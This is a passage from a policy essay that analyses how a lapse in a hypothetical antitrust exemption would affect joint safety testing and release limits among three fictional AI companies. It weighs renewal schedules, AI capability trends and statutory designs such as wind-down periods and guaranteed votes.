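Some lawyers think ordinary antitrust law leaves more room than this. One answer the U.S. Chamber of Commerce offered its panel was that existing principles can already distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from other agreements. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing avenues give AI companies some protection without a waiver. If they are right, the lapse is mostly an inconvenience. But the companies would not find out until a court ruled, and they could hardly arrange one of these alternatives in the first week of October, so they would need to prepare it months before the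 deadline.

### Testing can restart, but a released model is out

Alder, Birch and Cedar could suspend their shared testing for 43 days without ruining it. They would lose six weeks of warnings, which could be serious if one of them found an urgent danger, but in November they could exchange everything they had learned. If Cedar left for good, Alder and Birch could still learn from each other. The companies might also keep exchanging warnings during the suspension, as most companies seem to have done during the first CISA 2015 lapse.

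The release limits are more fragile because each company's restraint depends on the others'. If Cedar releases its model, people who want to make a toxin can use it, whatever Alder and Birch do. Alder and Birch would also lose customers to Cedar while they held back their own models, so they would have less reason to keep waiting. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. He also recalls the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, asked developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused, and none could be confident that its rivals would.

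A lapse would also give the least committed company a respectable excuse to leave. Before October, Cedar would have to break a contract to release its model. During the lapse, it could say, perhaps truthfully, that its lawyers had told it to suspend the agreement. Alder and Birch would foresee this. By the spring of 2032, they might hesitate to hold back a model until the following winter, because they would expect Cedar to be free to release its own in October. The prospect of a lapse could therefore weaken the program before October, even if Congress then renewed the exemption on time.

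During the gap, each company could announce that, as its own policy, it will not release a model that fails the test. Felstead thinks that purely voluntary pauses raise little antitrust concern, but these companies would have just spent five years under a joint agreement, so a plaintiff would argue that the agreement had never ended. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and decide when a developer must pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test could still keep another company's product off the market.

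### How often to renew

Annual renewals would let Congress react quickly to new technology but would also give it many chances to miss a deadline. If, for illustration, each renewal date independently carried a 20 percent chance of a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse in *n* renewals would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Renewal every | Renewal dates in ten years | Chance of at least one lapse | Doublings of AI time horizons between renewals |
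|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 10 | 89% | 3.3 |
| 3 years | 3 | 49% | 10 |
| 5 years | 2 | 36% | 16.7 |
| 10 years | 1 | 20% | 33.3 |

The six-year program would face one renewal under a five-year exemption and five under an annual one, so its chance of a lapse would be 20 percent with the five-year exemption and 67 percent with the annual one.

The 20 percent figure may be too low. Congress has renewed CISA 2015, the college aid exemption and ACPERA 11 times in all, and five of those renewals came after a lapse. At that rate, even two five-year renewals would carry about a 70 percent chance of at least one lapse. The temporary powers in the DPA have lapsed much less often, with gaps after only a small share of more than 50 renewals. These laws differ too much to give a reliable average.

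Lapses also tend to cluster, because the same dispute can block several renewals in a row, as happened with CISA 2015. With several lapses falling in the same year, the chance of at least one lapse under annual renewals would be somewhat lower than 89 percent, but that year would be worse for companies.

The last column of the table shows *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would double ten times in three years and about seventeen times in five.

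Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks by November 2026. Ten doublings would turn 27 hours into about 14 years of full-time work, and five years of doublings would turn it into about 1,400 years. These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast, and it is hard to say what a 1,400-year task would be.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of the recent past. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. With a 10 percent error either way, three years would span between nine and eleven doublings. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At this pace, though, an error that large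 would change the date when models reach a given level by only about four months.

A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. If real abilities grow more slowly than benchmark scores, an exemption will take longer to become outdated.

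Even half as many doublings would be a lot of change in one five-year term. The tests that Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed on in 2027 might be useless by 2030, or all three companies might have a reliable safeguard and no reason to keep delaying. Either change would come to light sooner with an annual deadline, but the deadline would very probably break the release limits at some point. Congress can avoid much of this trade-off by having somebody review the agreements often without putting the whole statute at risk.

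### Designs that would have helped in 2032

For this program, the best design is probably a long-lasting statute with short terms for each agreement. If Congress insists on a five-year statute, the most useful addition would be a protected wind-down period.

| Design | Position on October 1, 2032 |
|---|---|
| Long statute with two-year approvals | Approval runs until September 2033 |
| One-year protected wind-down | Release limits stay protected until September 2033 |
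| Required evaluation a year before expiry | Congress has a report, but the exemption lapses |
| Guaranteed vote by June 30 | Renewal in place if it passed, or three months' warning if it failed |
| Expiry triggered by an event | Exemption continues unless an official has declared the event |

With a long-lasting statute and short agreement terms, officials would have reviewed the program in 2029 and 2031, much as they must review agreements every five years under section 708 of the DPA. They could have dropped a useless test or narrowed the release limits without waiting for Congress. S. 5105 would be long-lasting, but it doesn't limit agreements to short terms.

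The main drawback is that the companies would depend on officials instead of Congress. An administration that dismisses their request as "moat-digging" might refuse to renew an agreement for reasons that have little to do with its safety, while a friendlier one might approve anything. The government would also need staff who understand both antitrust and AI testing. Officials can miss deadlines too, so the law should keep an approval in force while a timely application is pending, as the Administrative Procedure Act already does for many federal licenses. Under that rule, however, a bad agreement would stay in force while a slow agency decided. And if the statute were a mistake, a minority of senators could block its repeal.

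With a wind-down clause, agreements that companies signed before the exemption expired would stay protected for one more year. The 43-day lapse would then have almost no effect on the program. If Congress never renewed the exemption, the companies would have time to find safeguards for Cedar's model or to decide separately what to do with it.

If Congress let the exemption expire because companies had abused it, the wind-down would subject customers to that abuse for another year. Companies might also rush to sign agreements in the last weeks before expiry. Congress could exclude agreements less than six months old from the wind-down and let the attorney general ask a court to end an abusive one early. It should also limit the clause to existing promises, so that nobody could add new release limits during the wind-down. A wind-down would somewhat reduce the pressure on Congress to act on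 time, but that pressure did not work very well for CISA 2015.

A required evaluation in September 2031 would have given Congress a year to read it. It could not have prevented the lapse, because nobody in Congress was waiting for more evidence, but it would have been useful for showing whether the exemption deserved renewal and what to change. The evaluator should record simple facts, such as how many models failed, how long the companies held them back and whether the safeguards then passed. The European Commission got its most useful evidence about shipping by counting consortia.

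The companies would have to keep and disclose records. These could include unpublished test failures that could help an attacker or embarrass a developer, and any failure that was published could help a plaintiff. With only three companies in the program and no similar group outside it, the evaluator also could not say with much confidence what would have happened without the program. Congress would need to decide in advance whether an inconclusive evaluation counts for or against renewal.

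Congress could guarantee a vote on renewal by requiring both chambers to hold one by June 30, 2032, limiting debate, and preventing committee chairs from blocking the bill. It has used similar procedures for trade agreements. Senator Josh Hawley told a 2026 hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give the AI companies an exemption. Under this procedure, a senator like him could vote against renewal but could not stall it the way Rand Paul stalled the renewal of CISA 2015.

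This would take the filibuster away from opponents, which is a real concession if they think the exemption mostly serves the companies. Members would also have less chance to amend the law, because these procedures usually limit amendments. The guarantee is limited, since each chamber can change its own rules and the president could still veto the bill.

The exemption could expire when an event removes the reason for it, for example when companies have a reliable safeguard against the danger, or when anyone can download a foreign model with the same abilities. A budget fight in October would then not end the program while it was still needed.

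The difficulty is knowing when the event has happened. If the law made the exemption end automatically, Alder's lawyers could never be sure that it was still in force, and a plaintiff could claim years later that it had ended in 2030. A trigger tied to a benchmark would be especially risky, because METR is having trouble keeping its tests up to date with the models. It would be safer to end the exemption only after an official published a finding and gave six months' notice. That would give the companies certainty, but customers would have to wait another six months for models that there was no longer any reason to hold back, and the exemption could stay in force indefinitely if the official never made the finding. A fixed end date as a backstop would prevent that, although the exemption could then lapse because Congress didn't renew it in time.
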